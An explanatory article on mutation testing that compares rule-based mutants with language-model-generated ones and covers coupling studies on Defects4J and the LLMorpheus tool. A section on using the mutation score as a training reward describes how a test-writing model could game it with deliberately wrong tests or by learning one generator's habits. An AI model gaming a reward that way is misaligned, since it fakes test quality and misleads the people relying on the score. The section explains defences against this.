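# Rule-based versus language-model-generated mutants for scoring tests

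## How mutants score a test suite

Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests would catch mistakes. It makes many copies of a correct program, called the reference program, and puts one small deliberate fault in each copy. These faulty copies are called mutants, and the tests run against every one. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the reference program and fails on the mutant. A mutant that no test kills survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

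Richard Lipton proposed the idea as a student in 1971 and published it with Richard DeMillo and Fred Sayward in 1978. Two assumptions justify planting such small faults. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so most real mistakes are slight departures from the right behaviour. The coupling effect is that simple faults combine into complicated ones, so tests that catch the simple faults should also catch most of the complicated ones. For decades the technique was used mostly in research. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) dates its spread in industry to roughly the last five years, with Google and Meta among the companies that have reported on it.

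For most of the history of mutation testing, fixed rewriting rules, such as "replace one comparison sign with another", produced the faults. A language model can now write them instead. The choice affects how readers should interpret a mutation score, because the same tests can do well against one set of faults and badly against another. It also affects the tests themselves, because researchers have begun to train test-writing models with the score as the reward.

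### What it takes to kill a mutant

Take a shop that charges 5 for shipping and waives the fee on orders of 50 or more:

```python
def fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Three tests accompany it. They assert that `fee(20)` is 5, that `fee(50)` is 0 and that `fee(80)` is 0.

Changing `>=` to `>` produces a mutant that differs from the reference program only when the total is exactly 50. A test kills this mutant only if it reaches the changed code, the change alters the program's state, and an assertion (the line that compares the actual result with the expected one) fails as a result. All three tests reach the comparison. With totals of 20 and 80, the comparison gives the same result under either operator, so the mutation does not alter the state. At 50, the comparison is true in the reference program and false in the mutant, so the mutant returns 5 and the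 assertion fails.

A test can miss a mutant at any of these steps. If the mutation changes the returned 0 to a 1, the test with a total of 20 never reaches the changed line. The assertion `fee(50) is not None` passes even when the fee is wrong, because it checks only that the function returns something.

Mirian-Hosseinabadi (2024), in *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing*, splits the last step in two. The altered state has to propagate to the output, and the tester has to observe that part of the output. A function that returns the smaller of two numbers, A and B, shows why propagation needs its own condition. The function sets a variable `minVal` to A, overwrites it with B if B < A, and returns it. A mutant sets `minVal` to B at the start. Every test reaches that line, and the state differs whenever A and B differ. But if B is smaller,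 the next line sets `minVal` to B anyway, so the inputs 5 and 3 give 3 in both versions. A test can therefore catch the mutant only if A ≠ B and B is not less than A, which means B > A. With 3 and 5, for example, the mutant returns 5 instead of 3. Some researchers use a looser standard, weak killing, which requires only that the state differ right after the mutated line, so 5 and 3 would be enough. An ordinary test suite checks only results, so it can kill a mutant only when the output differs.

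Mirian-Hosseinabadi's other mutant of the same function replaces the comparison B < A with B < `minVal`. At that point `minVal` always equals A, so no input can make the mutant's state differ from the reference program's. This is an equivalent mutant, which always behaves the same as the reference program despite the different text, so no valid test can kill it.

### Where the mutants come from

A rule-based generator makes mutants by applying mutation operators, its fixed rewriting rules, wherever they fit in the program. Five kinds are common:

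| Operator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `a = b + c` | `a = b - c` |
| Relational | `if a < b` | `if a <= b` |
| Logical | `if a and b` | `if a or b` |
| Constant | `i = 42` | `i = 43` |
| Statement deletion | `save(order)` | the line disappears |

A rule-based score depends on which operators a tool has and which of them it switches on, and tools differ a good deal in both. *Mutation Testing Advances* (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, 2017) describes five operators as the usual minimum: arithmetic, relational and logical replacement, and the insertion of absolute values and unary signs. This set has no general rule for constants and none for deleting statements. PIT, a tool for Java, has 29 operators by Wang and colleagues' count, but leaves many of them off by default because they produce mutants that are too easy to detect or often equivalent. Stryker, a tool family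 that includes JavaScript and .NET versions, has an operator that empties an entire block of code (*Supported mutators*).

A language model generates mutants from a prompt that contains the code and asks for a certain number of faulty versions. Some prompts, such as the one Wang and colleagues wrote, also include examples of real bugs to imitate. The model can add logic that no mutation operator contains, but it can also return code that does not compile or that repeats the original unchanged.

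### One suite, two scores

Here are nine mutants of `fee`, with what each returns on the three test inputs. The reference program returns 5, 0 and 0.

| Source | Change | Total 20 | Total 50 | Total 80 | Tests that kill it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | `>=` becomes `>` | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Rule | `>=` becomes `<` | 0 | 5 | 5 | all three |
| Rule | 50 becomes 51 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Rule | 0 becomes 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 50 and 80 |
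| Rule | 5 becomes 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Language model | swaps the two fees | 0 | 5 | 5 | all three |
| Language model | rounds the total first | 5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Language model | ships an empty basket free | 5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Language model | truncates the total to an integer | 5 | 0 | 0 | none (equivalent) |

The tests kill all five rule-based mutants, a score of 100%, but only one of the four language-model mutants, a score of 25%.

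Two of the three surviving mutants expose gaps in the test suite. One rounds a total of 49.60 up to 50 and gives the customer free shipping; a test asserting that `fee(49.60)` is 5 would kill it. A test asserting that `fee(0)` is 5 would kill the empty-basket mutant. No test can kill the third, which truncates the total. It cuts 50.70 down to 50, for example, but the fee never changes because a total is at least 50 exactly when its whole-number part is. Without that mutant, the score is 1/3, or 33%. If it is counted, even a suite with both missing tests scores only 75%.

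The example shows only that this outcome is possible. Its mutants are invented, and one could just as easily invent a set in which the language model's faults are the trivial ones.

### What counts in the denominator

The formula looks simple:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants counted

It is hard to decide which mutants should be counted. In the table, three language-model mutants return the same output as the reference program on every test. Better tests could kill two of them, and no test can kill the third, but the test results don't show which is which. No algorithm can identify unkillable mutants in every case, because deciding whether two programs always behave alike is an undecidable problem.

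Wang and colleagues define the ideal score as the number of killed mutants divided by the number that compile, excluding duplicates and equivalents from the divisor. In practice they exclude only the duplicates, because they assume equivalent mutants are few enough to ignore. Leaving the equivalents in lowers the score for `fee` by eight percentage points. Whether it is harmless for real programs depends on the generator.

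A mutant can also be equivalent because of the surrounding code. In an example from PIT's *Basic Concepts*, a line sets `i` to 2 and a later line checks that `i >= 1`. Changing the check to `i > 1` makes no difference there, though it would elsewhere. Other mutants change behaviour that nobody wants to test, such as what a program writes to its log. PIT avoids these by skipping lines that call common logging libraries.

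The word "duplicate" has two meanings in this literature. Wang and colleagues use it for a mutant whose text is identical to that of the reference program or another mutant, which a simple comparison can detect. Papadakis and colleagues use it for mutants that behave like each other but differently from the reference program. The fee-swapping mutant is a duplicate in this second sense because it does exactly what the rule-based mutant with `<` does for every total, although their text differs. The same tests score 6/9 (67%) on all nine mutants, 6/8 (75%) when the equivalent mutant is removed, and 5/7 (71%) when the two duplicates are also counted as one.

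Papadakis and colleagues also warn about subsumed mutants, which die whenever some other mutant dies. Only a total of exactly 50 kills the mutant with `>`, and that total also kills the one with 51, so the second mutant is subsumed. A test at 50 and any one test below 50 together kill all five rule-based mutants. The 100% score therefore reflects two separate requirements rather than five, and the test at 80 adds nothing to it. Subsumed mutants inflate the score without requiring any further tests.

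Tools add their own scoring conventions. Stryker's *Mutant states and metrics* defines a mutant that causes an endless loop as detected, since the tests would never finish, and excludes mutants that cause compile or runtime errors from the score. Stryker also reports a score that counts only mutants in code that the tests execute. Without the test at 20, the `fee` suite never runs the line that returns 5, so the ordinary score on the rule-based mutants falls to 4/5 while the covered-code score stays at 100%.

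### Comparing two sources of mutants

Comparing rule-based mutants with those generated by language models requires answering four questions. How closely do the mutants resemble mistakes that programmers make? Do the tests that catch real bugs also kill the mutants? How many mutants are equivalent to the original program? Could a model trained on the score learn patterns specific to one generator?

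Realism, the subject of the opening question, can mean that a mutant looks like something a programmer would write, or that it fails the way a real bug does. The rounding mutant looks realistic because rounding money too early is a familiar mistake. Deciding whether it also stands in for real faults requires a record of real faults.

Coupling uses such a record. Suppose an earlier version of the shop's code had `>` by mistake, and a developer fixed it and added the test at 50. That test is the bug's triggering test because it fails on the buggy version and passes on the corrected one. A mutant is coupled to a bug if at least one of the bug's triggering tests kills it. Four of the five rule-based mutants of `fee` are coupled to this bug, and so is one of the four mutants from the language model.

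The definition is loose enough to count the mutant that charges 1 instead of 0 as coupled, though that change has nothing to do with the boundary at 50. Wang and colleagues' study has a stricter category, which requires a mutant to fail every triggering test and no other. The mutants with `>` and with 51 meet that standard, but the one that charges 1 does not, because it also fails at 80.

Wang and colleagues also compute a real-bug detection rate, the share of real bugs for which a generator makes at least one coupled mutant. This rate measures the generator, not the quality of a test suite. It can differ sharply from the share of mutants that are coupled, because a generator may produce many coupled mutants for a few bugs and none for the rest. Since one coupled mutant per bug is enough, a generator that makes more mutants per program has more chances to produce one.

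No test can kill an equivalent mutant, so each one lowers the highest score a suite can reach and wastes the time of any developer who tries to kill it. A suite might score low on a language model's mutants because the mutants are subtle or because many of them are equivalent. Telling which requires an independent check of the surviving mutants.

### The score as a reward

The question about learnable habits arises from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Here the model is a test writer, and each attempt is a test or a whole suite. In the method of Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, the basic reward for a suite is

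reward = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference program + 0.8 × mutation score

with further terms for short suites and for the contribution of each test. The three tests for `fee` all pass on the reference program, so they earn 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 on the rule-based mutants. On the language model's four they earn 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

Coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, is faster to compute than a mutation score, because every mutant needs its own test run. By the estimate in the *Tutorial* for Cosmic Ray, a rule-based Python tool, running a ten-second suite on 1,000 mutants takes about 2.7 hours. But Huang and colleagues give coverage no weight, because a model can achieve it with assertions that check nothing. A test that only requires `fee(20)` and `fee(80)` to return something runs every line of the function but kills none of the nine mutants.

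The mutation score also has a loophole, so a test must first pass on the reference program. For example, a test asserting that `fee(20)` is 7 is wrong, but none of the nine mutants in the table returns 7 for that input either. The test therefore fails on all nine, including the equivalent mutant, and a scoring program that skipped this check would record nine kills. Writing wrong tests would then be the easiest way for a model in training to get a perfect score.

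Ordinary mutation tools face the same problem, so they first run the tests on the unchanged program. Cosmic Ray's documentation calls the results "essentially useless" if that run fails. *Baseline tests*, part of the manual for the Rust tool cargo-mutants, explains that the tool would probably report most mutants as caught when the failures had nothing to do with the mutations. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the same check into training. It runs each test on the correct solution first and penalizes a failure, with a penalty of −1 in the paper's table of settings but −10 in its description of the code. Huang and colleagues also give a failing test negative credit. The check assumes that the reference program is correct. If that program contains a bug, a test that asserts the correct answer fails the check and is penalized.

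Even with the loophole closed, a test writer learns to write only tests that kill its mutants. Zhu and colleagues reward newly killed mutants and penalise a test that kills none. With the five rule-based mutants of `fee`, the test at 20 kills two and the test at 50 kills the other three. A test at 49.60 would expose the rounding mistake, but it is penalised because it kills no new mutants. Over many programs, a writer under this rule could learn to test only exact boundaries, because that is where a relational operator makes its changes. Mutants from a language model may also follow patterns. If the model often adds a special case for empty input, the writer can learn to include an empty input every time.

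An experiment can measure whether this happens, and how much it matters, by using a held-out generator, which is a source of mutants or real bugs not used in training. A test writer that has learned only the training generator's patterns will keep improving on that generator's mutants but gain little on the held-out mutants or bugs.

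## Rule-based mutants and 357 real Java faults

Rule-based mutation testing relies on the competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect, and neither is obviously true. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) described the coupling effect as happening "in many cases". They also wrote that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct", but Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) point out in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* that the 1978 paper gives no proof of this.

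Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, stated both assumptions in a form that could be proved or refuted. They consider a program and its neighbourhood, the set of all programs close to it, meaning those a competent programmer might have written instead. The competent programmer hypothesis is that at least one program in this neighbourhood is correct. The mutants are a small part of the neighbourhood. The coupling effect is that tests that distinguish the program from every mutant also distinguish it from the rest of the neighbourhood, leaving aside programs that behave identically.

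They proved this for decision tables, a very simple kind of program. Each rule in a table lists the conditions it requires (yes, no or "don't care") and the actions that follow. A mutant changes one "don't care" to a yes or a no. Tests that kill all the killable mutants and use every rule at least once will also expose any other well-formed table that has the same conditions and actions but behaves differently. The proof requires each rule to have its own set of actions, and Budd and colleagues use a pair of tables to show that the result can fail otherwise. For a language like Java, the question is empirical and takes a large collection of real faults to answer.

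### Adding one test at a time

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, built such a collection from five open-source Java programs totalling 321,000 lines of code: a charting library, a compiler, and libraries for mathematics, dates and general utilities. They started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. For 437 of these, they found a test that failed because of the fault and passed after the fix. They then removed unrelated edits by hand and discarded the cases where they could not separate those edits from the fix. This left 357 faults, each with a faulty and a fixed version that differ only by the fix. The faults became Defects4J, a benchmark that much of the later research uses.

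The experiment imitates a developer who discovers a bug that the existing tests missed, then adds or strengthens one test to expose it. Just and colleagues compared each suite with and without this triggering test. Some faults have several triggering tests, so there were 480 pairs of suites. The tool Major made 230,000 mutants of the fixed programs by replacing constants and operators, modifying branch conditions and deleting statements. It mutated only the classes that the fix had changed. The scores include equivalent mutants, but these don't affect the comparison because neither suite in a pair can kill them.

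A fault counts as coupled if its triggering test kills at least one mutant that the rest of the suite misses. This is stricter than only requiring the triggering test to kill a mutant. In the `fee` function, for example, the bug put `>` where `>=` belonged. If the suite already has the tests at 20 and 80, the triggering test at 50 kills four of the five rule-based mutants, but the other tests already kill two of those. Only the mutants with `>` and with 51 are new kills.

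By this measure, 262 of the 357 faults (73%) were coupled to the mutants. The figure includes some easy cases, in which the triggering test was the first to run a piece of code and killed many mutants just by getting there. Just and colleagues therefore split the 480 pairs by whether the triggering test increased statement coverage:

| Statement coverage | Pairs of suites | Pairs with new kills | Average new kills |
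|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | 222 | 209 (94%) | 28 |
| Unchanged | 258 | 153 (59%) | 2 |

The 59% is a better guide to what mutants add, because a developer can find unexecuted code with a coverage tool and much less work. An average of two new kills also means that very few of a program's mutants are related to a given fault.

When coverage did not change, real faults were more often coupled to mutants that alter a comparison (such as `<` for `<=`), alter a connective (`or` for `and`) or delete a statement than to other mutants. Just and colleagues suggest that running the code is often not enough to kill these mutants, as with the `>` mutant of `fee`. Many deletions remove only a side effect, which a test will miss unless it checks for it.

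The researchers also tested whether suites with higher mutation scores are better at finding faults. To get many suites per fault, they generated 35,141 with three test-generation tools. For 194 faults, some suites found the fault and others missed it. The suites that found the fault had significantly higher scores for 182 of the 194, even when the comparison used only mutants in code that both suites ran. The chance that a suite that found the fault scored higher than one that missed it averaged between 66% and 81%, depending on the program. It would be 50% if the score were unrelated to fault detection.

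### The 95 faults without a coupled mutant

Just and colleagues inspected the other 95 faults by hand. In 25 cases, an existing operator was too weak. For example, tools usually do not delete `return` and `break` statements, because the resulting Java code may not compile. This accounts for 12 of the faults. In one of them, a developer of the utilities library had left out `return false` at the end of a `switch` case, so execution continued into the next case. In another program, the code called `indexOf`, which finds the first dot in a name, when it needed `lastIndexOf`.

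Seven faults required a new operator that could be written as a general rule. In one, the charting library put a tooltip's text into a web page without escaping its special characters. An operator that replaces a call such as `htmlEscape(text)` with plain `text` would reproduce this mistake. In another, the mathematics library computed `-dim / 2` with integers, which in Java gives −1 rather than −1.5 when `dim` is 3. An operator that replaces a constant such as 2.0 with the integer 2 could imitate this.

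Just and colleagues could think of no suitable operator for the remaining 63 faults. In 37 of them, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. Seven came from superfluous code, such as a special case in the compiler that made a function return early. To imitate this, a rule would have to produce the special case itself, as the language model did in the shipping example when it made empty baskets ship free. In another five, the program called the wrong one of its own methods, such as `getPct` (a percentage) instead of `getCumPct` (a cumulative percentage). This resembles the `indexOf` mistake, except that a tool's author can't list the methods people confuse in every program, as they can for the standard library.

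Some of the 63 faults are hard to imitate because they depend on unusual values. One program used `u * v == 0` to check whether either number was zero. With 32-bit integers, 65,536 × 65,536 overflows to 0, so the check can succeed when neither number is zero. Four others depend on context. In one, the code read a field directly instead of calling a helper method that first checks whether the field is empty. Major could mutate the helper, but other tests already killed those mutants, so the triggering test killed no additional mutants.

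### Does suite size explain the correlation?

Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that a larger suite tends to kill more mutants and find more faults simply because it has more tests.

Suppose a program has ten mutants and ten available tests. Each test kills exactly one mutant, no two tests kill the same one, and only one test finds a real bug. A suite of one randomly chosen test scores 10% and has a 10% chance of finding the bug, while a suite of nine scores 90% and has a 90% chance. If half the suites have one test and half have nine, the correlation between score and bug detection is 0.8, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. But all suites of the same size have the same score, so the score doesn't help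 predict which suites of a given size find the bug.

Papadakis and colleagues tested this on 231 of the Defects4J faults and 68 faults in C programs. For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with generated ones and drew 10,000 random suites of each size they studied. When they mixed suites of different sizes, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. At a fixed size, they dropped to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

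Mutants can still be useful as targets when the correlation is low. In the ten-test example, only the test that finds the bug can kill its particular mutant, so a tester who kills all ten mutants will also find the bug. Papadakis and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they compared the tenth of suites with the highest mutation scores with random suites of the same size. The high-scoring suites were significantly better at finding 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults, with average gains of 11 and 46 percentage points. Most faults had at least one mutant that failed on nearly the same tests as the fault did, but only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like the fault. The researchers attribute the weak correlations to the other 99%.

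Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, replied that fixing the suite size is the wrong method. Four of them had also worked on the 2014 study. They object that size and score rise together, as in the ten-test example, so the data cannot show which one leads to finding the bug. Extra tests might help because they check more behaviour, which is what the mutation score is supposed to measure. Developers also don't choose a number of tests and then draw them at random.

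They also found a statistical problem. Fault detection is a yes-or-no outcome, and its correlation with a continuous score has a ceiling below 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share p of the suites finds the fault, the ceiling is

r_max = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. The ceiling is 0.80 when half the suites find the fault and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. It approaches zero as the outcomes become more lopsided. For 11 of the 20 suite sizes that Papadakis and colleagues used, most faults had a detection rate below 10% or above 90%.

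Chen and colleagues give four examples. The fixed-size suites below contain 10% of the available tests, and the sizes in the last column vary at random from 0 to 20%:

| Fault | Tests that find it | Correlation at fixed size | Correlation at varying sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 1,998 (42%) | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Math-6 | 152 (2.0%) | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Closure-100 | 23 (0.38%) | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Lang-51 | 1 (0.01%) | 0.62 | 0.39 |

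So many tests find Chart-24 that practically every suite of this size contains one. Detection then doesn't vary between suites, so the researchers enter the correlation as zero. Closure-100 has 6,068 available tests, 23 of which find the fault. A suite containing a tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23, which limits the correlation to at most 0.56. For Lang-51, fixing the suite size raises the correlation. Chen and colleagues argue that if size were merely inflating the relationship, controlling for it should lower the correlation for every fault.

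The reply's ceiling is only approximate. A suite with a tenth of the tests has a 10% chance of finding Lang-51, which should limit the correlation to 0.58. The observed value is 0.62, so the scores for that fault evidently do not follow the normal distribution that the ceiling assumes. The reply gives good reason to distrust the low fixed-size correlations but does not establish how strong the true relationship is.

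Chen and colleagues propose a comparison closer to real practice. They build one suite by adding a test only if it covers new code, and another by adding a test only if it kills a new mutant. Both methods found more faults than the same number of random tests. Coverage did at least as well as mutants until the suite had covered all the code it could, and the best strategy was to switch from coverage to mutants at that point. The two camps therefore agree that trying to kill mutants leads to tests that find more real faults.

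They also suggest a graded measure, probabilistic coupling, which is the share of a mutant's killing tests that also find the real fault. For the boundary bug in `fee`, the value is 1 for the mutant with `>`, because only the test at 50 kills it. It is 1/2 for the mutant that charges 1 instead of 0 and 1/3 for the one with `<`. Chen and colleagues then take the highest value across all mutants, so the many irrelevant ones don't lower the result.

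Suite size may matter less when language models write the tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, collected 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 buggy methods in Defects4J. The number of tests had almost no correlation with the mutation score (0.03 across all models). *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports a negative correlation between the two (−0.31). In the Defects4J study, when the models worked from the correct version of the code, those with higher mutation scores also found more real bugs (a correlation of about 0.70 at a fixed suite size), but the relationship was weak among suites from a single model.

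That weakness matters when using the mutation score as a reward, because training compares several attempts by the same model. The evidence is indirect, though, because each data point in the single-model analysis combines suites for 100 randomly chosen methods, whereas training compares alternative suites for one program.

### Faults that rules cannot write

A mutant can be coupled to a fault without resembling it. Stein and colleagues measured resemblance by searching for sequences of mutations that turn the fixed version of a Defects4J file back into the faulty one. With PIT's default rules, they found such a sequence for only 14 of 471 changed files (3%), each requiring just one mutation. Adding five rules, including one that replaces any name with another valid name, raised the total to 27.

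Just and colleagues used another tool and somewhat different bugs, but the gap between 3% and their 73% is too large for those differences to explain. Rule-based mutants seem to work as substitutes for real faults mainly because the same tests catch both, and seldom because they reproduce programmers' mistakes. The case for using them therefore depends more on the coupling effect than on the competent programmer hypothesis.

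Stein and colleagues still think the hypothesis is true. When they could recreate only part of a bug, they had usually managed at least half of the necessary edits. From this they estimate that ten or fewer mutations would be enough for 60% of the bugs, if the right operators existed. They acknowledge that the hypothesis would be false on a stricter reading, under which a single mutation should be enough.

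The missing operators are mostly ones that add code. PIT's rules only alter or delete code, so they cannot recreate a bug caused by an unwanted method call or an unwanted `if` block. A rule that inserted calls would have to choose from a practically unlimited number of combinations of method and location. Most would be useless, because a call with no effect creates an equivalent mutant, and a call that crashes the program creates a mutant that almost any test kills. An inserted `if` block would also need a sensible condition. Wrong algorithms and mix-ups between a program's own methods are also hard to imitate, because that requires some understanding of what the program is for. Stein and colleagues suggest learning mutations from a program's past bugs. A language model can write all these kinds of fault directly, but its mutants will not necessarily be coupled to more real bugs.

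## LLMorpheus: mutants written by filling gaps in JavaScript code

LLMorpheus uses fixed rules to choose which pieces of code to change and a language model to write the changes. *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2025) describes the tool and compares it with StrykerJS, the JavaScript version of Stryker.

### How the tool makes a mutant

LLMorpheus first parses the source files and looks for three kinds of code:

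- the condition of an `if`, `switch`, `while` or `do-while` statement
- the header of a loop, both as a whole and part by part
- in a function call, the function or object called, each argument, and the full list of arguments

It then writes a separate prompt for each piece it finds, with the word PLACEHOLDER in that position. A JavaScript version of the `fee` function would have only one such gap:

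```js
function fee(total) {
  if (PLACEHOLDER) return 0;
  return 5;
}
```

The model could fill this gap with `Math.round(total) >= 50` or with `total >= 50 || total === 0`, which would recreate the rounding and empty-basket mutants. It could not change the fee from 5 to 6, because LLMorpheus does not mask returned constants.

The prompt contains the original fragment and up to 200 lines of code around the gap. The model must write three buggy one-line replacements that behave differently from the original, and briefly explain how each would change the program's behaviour. The suggested changes are to operators, constants, variables, properties or functions. A separate instruction describes the model as an expert in mutation testing whose job is to find weaknesses in the tests.

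LLMorpheus extracts the code from the model's answer and discards any replacement that matches the original or repeats an earlier mutant. It parses the rest and discards those with invalid syntax. Parsing catches a missing bracket but not a misspelt variable name, which causes an error in JavaScript only when the line runs. Such a mutant counts as valid, and the first test to reach it usually kills it. A modified StrykerJS then runs the tests on each mutant and scores the results by its usual convention, which counts a mutant that times out as detected.

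### Mutants that StrykerJS cannot make

One of the packages in the study, zip-a-folder, compresses folders. A user complained that it demanded permission to write to the source folder, although it only needed to read it. The developer fixed this by removing `W_OK` (write access) from the permission check. LLMorpheus made similar changes to two nearby checks, shown here in shortened form:

```js
access(src, R_OK)                     // original
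access(src, W_OK)                     // mutant

access(targetBasePath, R_OK | W_OK)   // original
access(targetBasePath, R_OK)          // mutant
```

The first mutant checks for write access instead of read access. The second no longer checks that the library can write to the destination. StrykerJS cannot make either one because it has no rule that swaps one property for another or reduces an expression to one of its parts, and it mutates the `|` operator only inside conditions.

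Another package formats time zones. Newfoundland is 210 minutes behind UTC, but the code divided −210 by 60 and rounded down to −4, so it printed −04:30 instead of −03:30. The fix removed the minus sign first with `Math.abs`. Elsewhere in the same file, LLMorpheus replaced a call to `Math.abs` with `Math.round`, which leaves negative numbers negative. StrykerJS has only 20 rules for changing function calls, and none of them makes this replacement.

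A mutant can also look new but behave like one StrykerJS would make. In zip-a-folder, LLMorpheus changed the event that a piece of code waits for from `close` to `end`. Mistakes like this often mean the code never runs. StrykerJS would replace the event's name with a fixed dummy text, which has the same effect.

Tip and colleagues also tried to recreate four real bugs from Bugs.js, a collection of 453 JavaScript bugs. They placed gaps near each fix in the corrected program and compared the mutants' test failures with those of the original bug. In three cases, the model reproduced faulty code from the original. For example, the developers of the web framework Express had fixed a bug by adding a second argument to a function call, and one mutant removed that argument. In the fourth case, the model wrote different code that failed exactly the same tests.

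The buggy versions may have been in the model's training data. The fourth case suggests that memorisation is not the whole explanation, but four bugs are too few to estimate how often the method works. The researchers could not run a larger coupling study because most of the collection depends on outdated software incompatible with StrykerJS.

### Survivors in 13 packages

For the main evaluation, Tip and colleagues started with 25 packages from an earlier study and kept 13. Of the 12 they dropped, StrykerJS did not work on ten and took about ten hours on another. They dropped the twelfth, a file-system library, because its mutants corrupted files on their machine.

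The main experiment used CodeLlama 34B, Meta's code model. LLMorpheus sent it 3,376 prompts and received 9,967 replacements. It discarded 2,894 (29%) with invalid syntax, 156 identical to the original and 205 duplicates. Generating the mutants took 7 to 87 minutes per package and cost about $3.62 in total.

| | LLMorpheus | StrykerJS |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants | 6,712 | 4,969 |
| Killed | 3,237 | 2,767 |
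| Timed out | 320 | 246 |
| Survived | 3,155 | 1,956 |
| Mutation score | 53% | 61% |

LLMorpheus's mutants look considerably harder to detect in these totals largely because of one library, `q`. It accounts for 1,792 of LLMorpheus's surviving mutants and 927 of StrykerJS's, and its tests score only 12% with either tool. Without `q`, the scores are 71% for LLMorpheus and 74% for StrykerJS.

The package also affects which tool makes more mutants. `q` relies heavily on method calls, which LLMorpheus targets, so LLMorpheus made 2,035 mutants of it, compared with 1,058 from StrykerJS. Complex.js, a library for complex numbers, uses many arithmetic operators, and StrykerJS made slightly more mutants of it (1,302 against 1,199).

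To find out how many survivors were equivalent, two of the researchers examined up to 50 per package by hand:

| | LLMorpheus | StrykerJS |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors examined | 517 | 430 |
| Behave differently | 403 (78%) | 395 (92%) |
| Equivalent | 105 (20%) | 5 (1%) |
| Unclear | 9 (2%) | 30 (7%) |

The unclear cases include mutants that change the wording of an error message, which a developer may or may not consider a fault.

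The 20% figure gives small packages as much influence as large ones. In `q`, only two of the 50 survivors examined were equivalent. Weighting each package's rate by its number of survivors lowers the overall share to about 9%. That estimate is rough because more than half of the survivors come from `q`, whose rate is based on only two equivalent mutants.

In some packages, equivalent mutants account for most of the difference between the tools' scores. The time-zone package scores 87% with LLMorpheus and 96% with StrykerJS. Of the 29 LLMorpheus mutants that survive there, 17 are equivalent, and removing them raises the package's score to 94%.

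About 40% of the equivalent mutants follow a few patterns. Some add an extra argument to a function call, which JavaScript ignores. Others check for a missing value differently, or replace `substring` with the similar `slice`. Tip and colleagues expect that a tool could filter out most of these, but it would have to analyze the surrounding code. For example, `!x` and `x === null` give different results when `x` is 0, so swapping them produces an equivalent mutant only if `x` can never be 0 or another non-null value that JavaScript treats as false.

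### Temperature, model and prompt

StrykerJS makes the same mutants every time it runs on the same code. With a language model, the result depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Tip and colleagues ran CodeLlama 34B five times at each of four temperatures. These are the results for Complex.js:

| Temperature | Distinct mutants across five runs | Mutants in all five runs |
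|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,217 | 1,181 (97%) |
| 0.25 | 2,354 | 447 (19%) |
| 0.5 | 3,196 | 205 (6%) |
| 1 | 4,200 | 17 (0.4%) |

Each run produced around 1,200 mutants at temperatures up to 0.5, and about 1,000 at temperature 1, where more of the generated code was invalid. At this highest temperature, nearly every run produced a different set of mutants.

Not every model gave repeatable results at temperature 0, although that setting should make a model choose its most likely answer each time. The counts below come from one run of each model over all 13 packages. The last column gives the lowest and highest share of a package's distinct mutants that appeared in all five runs.

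| Model at temperature 0 | Mutants | Survived | In all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B | 6,712 | 47% | 89–99% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 5,747 | 48% | 96–100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5,502 | 49% | 34–50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7,121 | 48% | 28–59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6,111 | 46% | 24–41% |

The table shows that a temperature of 0 does not guarantee the same mutants on every run. Its figures for GPT-4o mini come from the paper's appendix, whereas the main text gives that model the same range as Llama 3.3. All five models are old by late 2026, so newer ones might behave differently.

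The prompt mainly affected how many mutants the model produced. Asking for one replacement instead of three reduced the total from 6,712 to 2,333, while the share that survived barely changed (47% and 49%). Removing the suggested kinds of change, the explanations or the expert role made little difference. A minimal prompt, which only asked for code to fill the gap, produced 1,326 mutants. This total should be compared with the 2,333, since both prompts asked for a single replacement.

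### When a score must be repeatable

A mutation score can stay steady even when the mutants change. Five runs with GPT-4o mini on Complex.js gave scores between 60.5% and 61.0%, although only 41% of the distinct mutants appeared in every run. But on image-downloader, a much smaller package, the scores ranged from 62% to 72% with no change to the tests.

The main reason is the number of mutants. If each run drew n independent mutants and the tests killed a share p on average, the standard deviation of the score would be

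√(p(1 − p) / n)

This is 1.6 percentage points for the roughly 986 mutants of Complex.js and 5.7 points for the 67 of image-downloader. The actual values were lower, at 0.25 and 3.9 points, at least partly because many mutants recur from run to run, so the draws are not independent.

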